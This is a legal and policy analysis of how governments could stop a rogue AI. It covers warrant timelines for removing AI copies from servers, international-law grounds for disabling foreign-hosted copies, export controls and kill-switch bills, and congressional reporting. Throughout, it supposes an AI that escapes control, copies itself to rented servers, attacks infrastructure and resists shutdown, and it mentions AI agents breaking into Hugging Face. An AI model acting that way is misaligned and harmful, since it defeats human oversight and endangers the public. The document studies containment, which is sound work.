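Suppose a rogue AI has broken into 5,000 business servers in 30 districts and installed the same small program on each to run copies of the AI. The court deadlines below come from current law. The other times are estimates for a well-prepared team that finds a command the program will execute.

| Time after the FBI learns of it | Step |
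|---|---|
| Hours 0–2 | One victim consents, and agents copy the program. A designated officer approves emergency Pen/Trap monitoring. |
| Hours 2–12 | Analysts work out how to recognize an infected server and confirm that the servers are in at least five districts. |
| Hours 6–30 | Engineers build a removal command and test it on similar servers. Prosecutors draft the affidavit. |
| Hours 30–32 | A magistrate judge reads the application, swears in the agent by telephone and issues one warrant. |
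| Hours 32–56 | Agents send the command to every infected server they can reach. |
| By hour 50 | Prosecutors obtain the court order for monitoring that began at hour 2. |
| About day 15 | The warrant expires, and prosecutors apply again if infected servers remain. |
| Usually within 30 days of the removal | Owners get notice, if the judge allowed a delay. |

Before 2016, prosecutors would generally have needed a judge in each of the 30 districts. Now they need only one, and that step takes about two of the first 32 hours, so abolishing the warrant would save little time. A removal tool that engineers had tested beforehand might save most of a day. If the AI threatened lives during those hours, agents could enter the servers involved without waiting for the warrant.

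Past operations were slow to start. The FBI began accessing the Exchange servers 38 days after Microsoft disclosed the attacks, and the government applied for the Volt Typhoon warrant more than six months after a public warning about the group. An AI could spread to many more machines in that time. A warrant that described the infection, as the PlugX warrant did, would cover new American victims without another application, but it would not cover servers abroad.

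If the program did not respond to commands, agents would have to break into each server another way. The drafters of the 2016 amendment expected investigators to install software remotely, but the FBI told the judge in the Volt Typhoon case that it was not asking to do that. Installing software on 5,000 different business servers would be more likely to break something and would take longer to test. Asking hosting companies to disconnect the servers might be faster, but it would also take the owners' businesses offline.

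## Acting on computers in other countries

An American warrant gives the FBI no right to enter a computer in Frankfurt, and a rogue AI can rent one there as easily as in Ohio. Suppose copies of the AI on rented servers in London, Frankfurt and Paris are shutting down parts of the American power grid, and Cyber Command can disable all three. US law may let the president order this. But each server is in another country, so the president's legal adviser must also ask whether the operation would violate international law and, if so, what could excuse it.

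No treaty deals specifically with cyber operations. The adviser would start with the United Nations Charter and the 2001 articles on state responsibility, which set out when a state is responsible for breaking international law. The International Law Commission, a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, drafted the articles. Many advisers also use the non-binding *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which independent experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defense center, the CCDCOE. Governments' own statements on the law carry more weight, but only 37 states had published one by October 2026, according to Khotcholava's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026).

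Close allies disagree on the points that matter most here.

| | Does entering a server without damage breach sovereignty? | Can a state use self-defense against a non-state attacker? | Must a host state act once it knows of an attack from its territory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not necessarily | Yes | Not as a binding duty |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Not as a binding duty |
| Germany | Not if the effects are negligible | Yes | Yes |
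| France | Yes | No, with one past exception | Yes |

### When entry breaches sovereignty

If disabling the servers broke no rule, the adviser would not need an excuse. That is roughly the British view. Wright (2018), in *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, spoke as attorney general and accepted that states may not coercively intervene in each other's affairs. But he denied that international law contains any further rule against violating "territorial sovereignty" through a computer network. A successor, Braverman (2022), in *International Law in Future Frontiers*, repeated this and gave examples of coercion, such as making hospital computers stop working. Stopping an AI on one rented server in London would not come close, so on Britain's own reading the United States could do it without a legal excuse. (British hacking law is a separate matter.)

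France takes nearly the opposite position. It considers it a breach of sovereignty when a state launches any cyberattack on French systems or produces any effect on French territory by digital means, according to CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*. France decides case by case how serious a breach is and whether to respond.

Germany takes a middle position. In *On the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2021), the German government treats sovereignty as a binding rule, but says that negligible physical effects and minor loss of function do not violate it. Cutting off the Frankfurt server for an hour might be minor enough to avoid a violation, but wiping every machine in the building would not be.

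Most NATO members also treat sovereignty as a binding rule, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which summarizes a 2026 analysis from the NATO center. The United States has given the British view some support. China is moving further away from it. In July 2026 China gave the UN a position paper that adds a principle of "digital sovereignty" and a right of each country to choose its own path in AI, according to Xinhua's *中国发布《中国关于数智时代全球网络治理的立场文件》* (2026). China would probably object to American operators in a Shanghai data center, even if they were there to help.

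The British view gives a defender the most freedom, but it gives other states the same freedom. A foreign military that adopted it could access computers in a Virginia data center to stop an American model it distrusted. A drafter would do better to assume that any operation that changes something on a foreign machine needs a legal excuse.

### Consent

The best legal justification is permission from the host government. Under Article 20 of the International Law Commission's articles, valid consent makes an act lawful toward the state that gave it, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. Consent can even cover a use of force, according to CCDCOE's *Use of force*. The acting state doesn't have to show who the attacker is or whether it is a person, so consent works as well for a rogue AI as for a gang.

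Consent has to come from someone who can speak for the state. A hosting company in Frankfurt can disconnect its own server, but it cannot waive Germany's rights against the United States. Consent also covers only the actions the state approved. If Germany agrees only to a disconnection, Cyber Command is not permitted to erase the server's disks or touch the copy of the AI in Paris.

Getting consent quickly is difficult because an official who answers the phone in Berlin at 3 a.m. may not know whether she has the authority to give it.

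### Self-defense under Article 51

Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs" against a UN member. Of the four grounds, only self-defense and consent clearly permit force. The defender may do only what is necessary and proportionate to end the attack, and must report to the Security Council.

Most commentators reserve the term "armed attack" for grave uses of force, typically those that kill or injure people or destroy property. The United States applies it to any illegal use of force (CCDCOE's *Self defence*). A blackout that killed hospital patients could qualify, but the break-in at Hugging Face would not. Germany also requires the attack to be imminent and rules out strikes on a prospective attacker who has not begun to attack. American military orders use "imminent" less strictly.

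Article 51 does not specify who the attacker must be. In 2004 the International Court of Justice described it as covering an armed attack by one state against another, and France follows that reading. France invoked self-defense against Islamic State in Syria, but calls that an exceptional case involving a "quasi-State" and concedes that practice may change. Germany cites Islamic State and al-Qaeda as proof that non-state groups can commit armed attacks.

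Even if a group can commit an armed attack, it operates from some country's territory. The United States and a majority of the Tallinn experts hold that a victim may use force there if the territorial state is unwilling or unable to stop the group. Without such a rule, a country would have to put up with attacks whenever its neighbor was too weak to stop them. But the rule also permits force on the territory of a state that has attacked nobody, and the victim decides for itself whether that state is "unable". France rejects the rule for cyberattacks. It would hardly apply in London, Frankfurt or Paris anyway, because the authorities there could unplug a server and would probably want to. An adviser could argue that police who need six hours to act are "unable" to stop an AI that needs only one, but that would stretch a doctrine developed for territory that governments did not control.

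A rogue AI adds another difficulty, because the governments that accept self-defense against non-state actors had organizations of people in mind. Even if Article 51 depends on the attack and not on the attacker, as a lawyer could argue, an attack may have to be aimed at someone. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected an American self-defense claim against Iran partly because there was no evidence that mines in the Persian Gulf had been aimed specifically at the United States. An AI that knocks out a power grid while looking for computing capacity may not be aiming at anyone, so the cause would resemble an industrial accident even though the damage resembled that of a war.

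### Countermeasures and the duty to act on a warning

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes in response to another state's breach, to make that state comply with its obligations. Under Article 49 of the Commission's articles, it may target only the responsible state. It must be proportionate and may not involve force. The victim state should normally give notice first. France allows exceptions in urgent cases, and Britain says notice is not always required when responding to covert intrusions.

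The adviser therefore has to find a state that did something wrong. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) explains that when a state's own organ fields an autonomous system, Article 4 attributes the system's conduct to the state. On that reasoning, Britain would be responsible if its AI Security Institute's agents broke into a foreign ministry. OpenAI is a private company, so its agents' acts would be attributed to the United States only if the US government had directed or controlled the operation. Under the International Court's strict test, even financing and equipping a group is not enough.

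Countermeasures also work by applying pressure. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that the threat of retaliation cannot coerce an uncontrolled AI. A countermeasure would therefore have to put pressure on a government that could act against the AI.

That might be the host state. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights, a duty lawyers call due diligence. Germany applies it to cyberspace and to non-state actors. France expects states to take all reasonable measures, and holds that a failure to do so can justify countermeasures but never force. So on France's own view of the law, if the United States warned France about the server and France did nothing for two days, the United States could disable the server as a countermeasure.

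But the United States, like Britain, does not accept that due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace. Its lawyers would be accusing France of breaching a duty that the United States denies having. France could hardly reject the principle, but it could ask whether Washington would accept the same treatment the next time an American company's agents escaped control. Accepting the duty would somewhat limit the United States' freedom to act, but it would strengthen its claim to other countries' help.

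The duty begins when the host country knows about the activity, so a warning should identify the machine, describe what the AI is doing and include evidence that the host can check. None of these national positions sets a deadline in hours. The warning also needs to reach the right officials, and governments have a UN directory of contact points for this. They discussed the directory in July 2026 at the first substantive session of a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

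A host state that wanted to avoid the duty could argue that software has no legal obligations to other states and so cannot violate their rights. CCDCOE notes that states already disagree about whether non-state actors can violate sovereignty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a way around this objection by arguing that human rights law obliges states to address threats to life arising from their territory, including a rogue AI, whatever form the threat takes. But this obligation covers only threats to life, so it would not help a victim whose bank records were being deleted.

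### Necessity

In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and began spilling oil. The ship was registered in Liberia, which had not wronged Britain. After salvage failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil. No government protested, and the International Law Commission later cited the bombing in its commentary on necessity.

A rogue AI on an innocent company's server is more like that tanker than like an enemy's missile battery. Necessity excuses a breach of a duty owed to a state that is not at fault. *Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) calls this a "less imperilled State". Under Article 25 of the Commission's articles, the act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the affected states or of the international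 community. A state cannot invoke necessity if it contributed to the situation, or if the obligation it wants to breach excludes the plea.

None of this requires an attacker of any particular kind. A state can act against non-state actors without attributing their conduct to a government, as CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* explains. The national positions collected there are fairly generous about evidence as well:

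- Germany would allow the plea before anyone has established where an operation came from, though states should keep trying to find out.
- The Netherlands counts electricity, water and banking as essential interests. It does not require physical damage, but mere inconvenience is not enough.
- The Czech Republic, in 2024, accepted that a state may act before it has assessed the total damage, if the evidence reasonably available clearly establishes the peril.
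- Norway gives the example of disrupting an operation that runs on infrastructure in a third country, even if this violates that country's sovereignty.

Norway's example is nearly the same as the case of the three servers, so necessity is the closest fit for a state acting without the other country's consent. But it is a poor foundation for a *standing* authorization, because its conditions depend on facts that nobody can know in advance.

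A plea of necessity requires that there be no other way, and the Commission's commentary excludes the plea if other lawful means exist, even if they cost more or are less convenient. If the hosting company in Frankfurt would disconnect the server on request, the United States has to ask. Anyone who issued a general order for Cyber Command to act before asking would be assuming that no other lawful means existed. The requirement of a grave and imminent peril can also rule out early action against an AI that has so far only copied itself to a few foreign servers. In 1997 the International Court rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a dam project on the Danube, in part because the dangers it feared were too uncertain and too distant.

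Harm to others is just as hard to judge beforehand, because Cyber Command may not learn what else a server runs until after switching it off. Researchers have considered shutting down parts of the global internet, or wrecking electronics with a high-altitude nuclear detonation, as last resorts against a rogue AI. These more drastic measures would almost certainly fail the test, because either would seriously damage countries that had no part in the problem.

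The United States might also have helped to cause the emergency. The government is not automatically responsible for a private developer's mistakes, and its contribution has to be substantial. But if American officials had known for weeks that a company's containment was failing and had let it continue, a host state would certainly raise this.

Necessity is a defense that a state raises after the fact. A state that invokes it admits that its action would otherwise have been illegal, and may still owe compensation. Sweden expects the plea to succeed only rarely, and France treats invoking it as a political decision to be made case by case. *The plea of necessity in cyber emergencies* (Lahmann 2023) describes doctrinal questions about it as unresolved. A cautious president could tell Cyber Command to prepare a necessity case and the evidence for it, but should not tell a colonel that the strike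 already has legal approval.

After the *Torrey Canyon*, governments did not want to rely on necessity again. In 1969 they agreed on a convention that lets coastal states act on the high seas against a foreign ship that threatens them with major oil pollution. This gives them standing authority to act against a dangerous object with no enemy behind it. The coastal state must normally consult the ship's flag state first, but may skip this in extreme urgency. It must keep its measures proportionate and pay for damage beyond what was reasonably necessary.

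### Agreeing in advance

Countries could reach bilateral agreements on rogue AI sooner than a global convention, which would take years. U.S. Cyber Command's "hunt forward" operations are a partial model. Since 2018, it has sent teams abroad at the invitation of host governments to look for intruders on their networks. In the fall of 2020, one team spent about six weeks working with Estonian specialists on the Estonian Defence Forces' networks. Another went to Albania after Iranian cyberattacks in 2022. The host chooses the networks, and its own staff can remove what the teams find.

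These missions show that governments will let American military hackers into sensitive systems if they are asked properly and can watch. The missions also build the personal contacts that an emergency call would depend on. But they are planned visits to networks that the host government controls, and they do not give the Americans permission to disable a commercial server that neither government knew about until that day.

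A 2004 agreement between the United States and Liberia on ship searches comes closer to the speed needed. The United States can ask to board a Liberian ship on the high seas that it suspects of carrying material for weapons of mass destruction. If Liberia acknowledges the request but does not answer within two hours, the United States may treat the silence as permission to board and search.

A similar agreement for AI might provide that:

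- Each country keeps an official on duty who has legal authority to consent.
- A request identifies the machine, the harm and the proposed action.
- The host has a fixed time, perhaps an hour, to refuse or to disconnect the machine itself.
- If it does neither, the other country may block the machine's network traffic for a day but may not delete anything.
- Hospitals, government systems and other listed machines always require an explicit yes.
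- The country that acted reports what it did and pays for mistaken damage.

Silence should count as consent only for reversible steps, because acting on a data center in Paris is much more sensitive than boarding a freighter in mid-ocean. Some governments may refuse to treat silence as consent at all. Each government would also have to make sure its law lets the duty officer agree and protects the foreign operators from prosecution, and a country such as Japan would have to fit the arrangement to its own approval system. The United States would have to accept the same terms for servers in Virginia, which may be the hardest part to get through Congress.

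A dozen such agreements could cover much of the suitable hardware outside China, because large models need specialized chips and a fairly small number of countries have many of them. In a study of last-resort measures against a rogue AI, Michael Vermeer concludes that unilateral action at short notice would be risky and probably insufficient, and that countries need to coordinate before a crisis. For servers in countries that have signed nothing, the adviser would still have to call the host government and, if nobody answered, fall back on necessity.

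## Ordering a developer or data center to shut an AI system down

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's AI models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a license. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30 and the models returned the next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

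Officials feared that people could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for hacking. Neither model had gone rogue, but the episode still matters for rogue AI because the government stopped two widely used models without entering any computers. As long as an AI runs only on its developer's machines, the developer can usually stop it faster than the FBI or Cyber Command could.

### Export controls as a shutdown power

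The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to export sensitive technology. The department normally publishes a rule listing the items, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes the requirement immediately and in private. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never on anything like the scale of the Anthropic directive.

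The export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The letter therefore applied to a Canadian engineer working for Anthropic in California as well as to a customer in Toronto. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern.

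In a second letter on June 26, the Commerce Department let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. The letter also recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards for the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The license requirement had evidently given the department leverage over Anthropic.

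The first letter's legality is doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a provision allowing interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The second is hard to apply to every foreigner in the world.

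A more basic problem is that a person who uses a model over the internet receives only its answers, never the model itself. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The department could answer that a foreign rival can reproduce much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules let a company give a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code even though an expert might reconstruct the original code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court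 little to decide.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal basis plausible but called the order a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts." No published standard set out how dangerous a model had to be, what evidence officials needed, or what a company had to fix to get its model back. The facts were also disputed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had shown how to make Fable operate as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw it. Anthropic said the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws that rival models could also find. With a published standard, both sides would have known what they had to prove, although it would not have settled who was right. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write a standard and define a process.

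Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review. Ordinary license applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but "is informed" letters do not need their approval, according to S&P Global (2026). Skipping that review makes sense when officials have only minutes, but on Sacks's account they had already had time to ask Anthropic to act and hear it refuse.

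Export controls would work poorly against an out-of-control AI because they restrict who receives a technology, not whether it runs. A company that could check its users' citizenship could have kept both models running for Americans. An AI that had taken over part of its developer's network could keep running without any foreigner having access to it. The June letter also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to fix a dangerous model.

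### What other emergency powers could compel

The **Defense Production Act** of 1950 is best known for making factories put government orders first. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an allocation order can tell a company to stop using a facility for a particular purpose. The president could therefore try to order a data center to take chips away from a rogue AI and give them to the people fighting it.

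The Defense Production Act's regulations reserve allocation for shortages that priority orders cannot solve, so the government would have to argue that computing power was scarce when its real complaint was about what the computers were doing. A willful violation carries at most a $10,000 fine or a year in prison, which is a small penalty by the standards of the AI industry. The act has been more useful for getting information. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report on the training and testing of their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so anyone planning to rely on them would need to check that they are still in force.

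**Emergency economic powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions and freeze property after declaring an emergency. At least a substantial part of the threat must come from abroad, and the property must involve a foreign interest. The president could probably use the act to stop an American cloud company from renting servers to a Chinese firm that had lost control of its model. It would be much harder to apply to an American model running in Virginia for American customers. The act also exempts "informational materials," which might include a model and its answers, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

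**Emergency communications powers.** Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close radio stations in any national emergency, but wire communications, which include internet cables, only during a war or the threat of one. Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, shortly after Pearl Harbor. The president could use that power to cut a data center off from the outside world, but every customer there would lose service, and the AI would keep running inside. The government would also have to pay compensation. In 2010 senators proposed a narrower emergency power over important private networks, partly because they thought the 1942 power was too broad. Opponents called the proposal an "internet kill switch," and it never passed.

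In an emergency, government lawyers would have to spend the first hours deciding which of these laws to interpret broadly enough to cover a shutdown order. Two members of the House have proposed giving the government explicit power to order a shutdown instead.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on July 23, 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. It also cites OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, although the draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI said it was responsible.

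The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company if it operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, offers that system to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Its affiliates' revenue counts toward the total. The Act exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

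These tests would cover the largest AI companies but not some dangerous systems. A model that its developer uses only internally would fail the tests because it is not available to customers, and OpenAI's agents in July included a research model. A new company might have a powerful model and no revenue yet. The computing threshold will also exclude increasingly capable models over time, because it is set in dollars and computing keeps getting cheaper. The secretary of homeland security would update the definitions every year and could close some of these gaps.

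Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. The secretary would also have to consider whether to require gentler measures, including slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, and moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident, which is far too long for the report to help anyone stop it.

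The emergency power belongs to the secretary, acting through the director of CISA. The secretary must first decide that a covered incident has happened, such as an AI interfering with a lawful command to shut it down.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the order | The secretary consults the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence |
| As soon as practicable after it | The company saves the model's weights and records, tells users how the order affects them, and confirms that it has complied; CISA then checks |
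| Within 48 hours | The company may ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force |
| Within five days of that request | The secretary answers; silence counts as a refusal |
| Within 60 days of the order | The company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it |

The secretary must consult the other two officials but does not need their agreement. The bill makes no exception for when one of them cannot be reached. A phone call should satisfy the requirement, but the bill would be safer if its text made that explicit.

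The order must be proportionate, but unlike CISA's emergency directives, it does not have to state how long it lasts. A company whose main product is offline also can't wait months for a ruling. The court could probably pause the order before ruling, since the bill only prevents the request to the secretary from automatically pausing it.

**Penalties.** A company could owe up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The secretary would have to hold a hearing first if the company wanted one, so the company would not pay during the emergency. The attorney general could ask a federal court to order compliance, which might work within hours.

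The bill also excuses any violation caused by a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late report, but if a company tried to shut down its system in an emergency and the shutdown mechanism failed, it could apparently repair the mechanism three weeks later without having broken the law. The exception should not apply to the shutdown capability, which companies should have to test regularly.

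### Rival bills in the Senate

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler measure, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but would let the company decide whether to use it. On September 16, 2026, he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the danger. Kennedy refused, saying another study would only cause delay.

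Paul had a point about procedure. The next day he said that regulating a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor would be "crazy," according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026). His example about doctors is weaker, because Kennedy described a rule for companies selling advanced models, and those companies could build the switch once for all their customers.

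OpenAI already had a working off switch in July, so Kennedy's bill would not have made it act sooner. Requiring an off switch is worth enacting because a future model might be harder to stop, but that requirement would not oblige anyone to use the switch.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating a broader bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September. A power to block releases would not stop a model already in use, and it may not cover one that its developer never intends to release.

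Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that in September senators of both parties expected none of the AI bills before them to advance. The Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. President Trump had said he would become "Mr. Veto" if that happened, though Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, describes AI as one of the few subjects with support in both parties. Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants his bill passed before the new Congress begins in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it.

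### Britain's data centers and China's emergency system

An amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the government order data centers to shut down. The bill itself extends cybersecurity regulation to large data centers, so the government would already know who runs them. This approach has a major advantage over the American bills because it does not depend on the developer. A data center's operator can cut power or network cables even if the developer refuses to help, has lost control of the model, or is unknown.

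Closing a data center is also a much blunter measure. Many data centers rent space to customers who bring their own machines, and the owner may not know what those machines are running. An order to close the building could take a bank and a hospital offline along with the AI. Before issuing one, ministers should have to consider disconnecting only a single customer or row of machines.

Britain already has a broader power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations can ban specified activities, probably including running a particular AI system. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. The AI Kill Switch Act has no time limit, and these limits would be a good model for one. But ministers can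 use the 2004 act only if the need is urgent and ordinary laws might be too slow or ineffective, and they would have to write the regulations during the crisis.

Chinese proposals for handling a loss of control over AI build on the country's general emergency-management system. Chinese law sorts many kinds of emergency into four grades, and more senior levels of government take charge of the more serious ones. The national emergency plan, revised in 2025, already mentions AI safety. A separate cybersecurity law lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular area during a major public-security emergency if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves.

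An official using this system would already have a chain of command and could rehearse with the same people who handle floods and epidemics. The grades are less suitable for software because they reflect how much harm an event has caused or is likely to cause, and an AI that has copied itself to ten servers may not have harmed anyone yet. Restricting one region's network might also come too late if the copies had already reached another. Chinese companies would have little chance of getting a court to stop a shutdown, which makes the system faster but easier to abuse.

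### Objections to a government shutdown power

A president could misuse a shutdown order to punish a company or help its competitors. The June episode made this fear more concrete. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether officials now have a kill switch to use whenever somebody finds a flaw in a model.

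However, Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. On June 26 another developer limited the release of its new models at the government's request, though this may only mean that the pressure had spread. In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for new models but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only.

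The danger would remain if Congress rejected the AI Kill Switch Act, because the Commerce Department could send another letter at any time. The bill would at least require the secretary to determine that a defined incident has happened, report to Congress and face review by a court. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent statutory process. But officials could avoid the bill's conditions by using export controls instead, which the bill does not prevent. Congress should specify which law applies when the purpose is to shut a model down.

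**Harm to people who depend on the model.** Anthropic said the June order recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Some of them were security staff who used it to find flaws in their own systems. CEPA, a Washington think tank, concluded that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans. A shutdown could do more damage once hospitals and power companies rely on such models for work they cannot postpone. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the same concern about businesses.

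The harm depends heavily on how much officials switch off. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so many customers could presumably have moved to an older one. If only certain accounts are misbehaving, suspending them does not affect other users. The AI Kill Switch Act allows this, and the secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. But the Act does not require hospitals or power companies to have a backup, and a notice that arrives with the shutdown does not help a hospital without one. The regulators of hospitals and power companies could require backups now.

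A critic told Computer Weekly that criminals can run open or foreign copies that no American order can reach. Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has already done, such as giving itself a way back into a victim's network. The same critic warned that a shutdown switch would attract thieves, who might steal it or fake an order. These objections are all correct, and the risk of theft or fake orders is a good reason to require two people at the company to confirm any order through a separate channel.

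An AI agent can act on many outside machines while the model directing it runs in only one place, as in the Hugging Face break-in. An order to a developer is therefore most useful early, before an AI has copied its weights elsewhere.

| Measure | Who decides | Who must act | An escaped copy on another company's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | The company offering the model | Usually out of reach |
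| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company | Out of reach |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The government | The developer | Out of reach |
| British amendment | The government | The data center | Within reach if the server is in Britain |

If the weights have escaped, the government needs to give orders to whoever owns the servers. None of the American bills clearly lets it do that. The AI Kill Switch Act may cover a cloud company that sells access to the model and earns enough from it, but not one that merely rented a machine to a customer who turned out to be an AI. Congress could add a second kind of order, addressed to data centers and limited to disconnecting identified machines for a few days. Many cloud companies would probably comply with a request, but an order would help even those companies, particularly if Congress protected them from lawsuits by the customers they cut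 off.

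## Reviewing the action afterwards

Under a standing authorization, no official approves each action beforehand, so any check on a particular action has to come later. The people who acted must first tell someone outside their chain of command. That person then has to judge whether the action was lawful and sensible, and needs some way to change the orders, compensate a victim or punish an abuse. US law on secret and military operations has detailed rules for telling Congress about an action but provides much less for judging it or acting on that judgment.

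### What Congress must hear, and when

The earliest deadline falls before the operation begins and applies to covert action, in which the government hides its role. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to find in writing that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name the agencies involved and state whether outsiders will take part. The House and Senate intelligence committees normally receive it before the action starts. In extraordinary circumstances the president may show it only to the leaders of those committees and of the two chambers, but must give written reasons. Every 180 days the president must either let the full committees see it or give reasons again.

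In an emergency that leaves no time to write a finding, the president can decide at once, as long as someone records the decision, and then has 48 hours to turn the record into a finding. A president who does not tell Congress beforehand must do so "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reported that observers had described some past notifications to congressional leaders as oral and often cursory. Having no finding has more serious consequences than telling Congress late, because no agency may spend money on a covert action without one.

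Since 2018, clandestine military cyber operations have not needed a finding. Their main deadline comes afterward, under section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. The defense secretary must send written notice of a "sensitive military cyber operation" within 48 hours to the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. An operation is sensitive if it meets three conditions:

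- The armed forces carry it out.
- It is meant to have a cyber effect on a foreign terrorist organization, or on a country or its proxy forces, and the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities with the target.
- It carries a medium or high risk of collateral effects, political retaliation, unintended detection, or a gain or loss of intelligence. An operation that turns out to have medium or high collateral effects also qualifies, as does any other that the secretary thinks Congress should hear about.

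The section does not say what the notice must contain and sets no penalty if it is late or never arrives. The Pentagon makes the risk estimates, so an optimistic planner can avoid the notice requirement unless the operation goes visibly wrong. If news of a sensitive operation leaks, the secretary must tell the committees immediately, by telephone if necessary, and follow up in writing within 48 hours.

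Section 396 separately requires the secretary to notify the same committees within 48 hours whenever the military uses as a weapon any cyber capability that one of its departments has approved for that use under international law. This duty depends on the tool used, not the target. The section doesn't specify what the notice must contain or set a penalty for failing to send it either.

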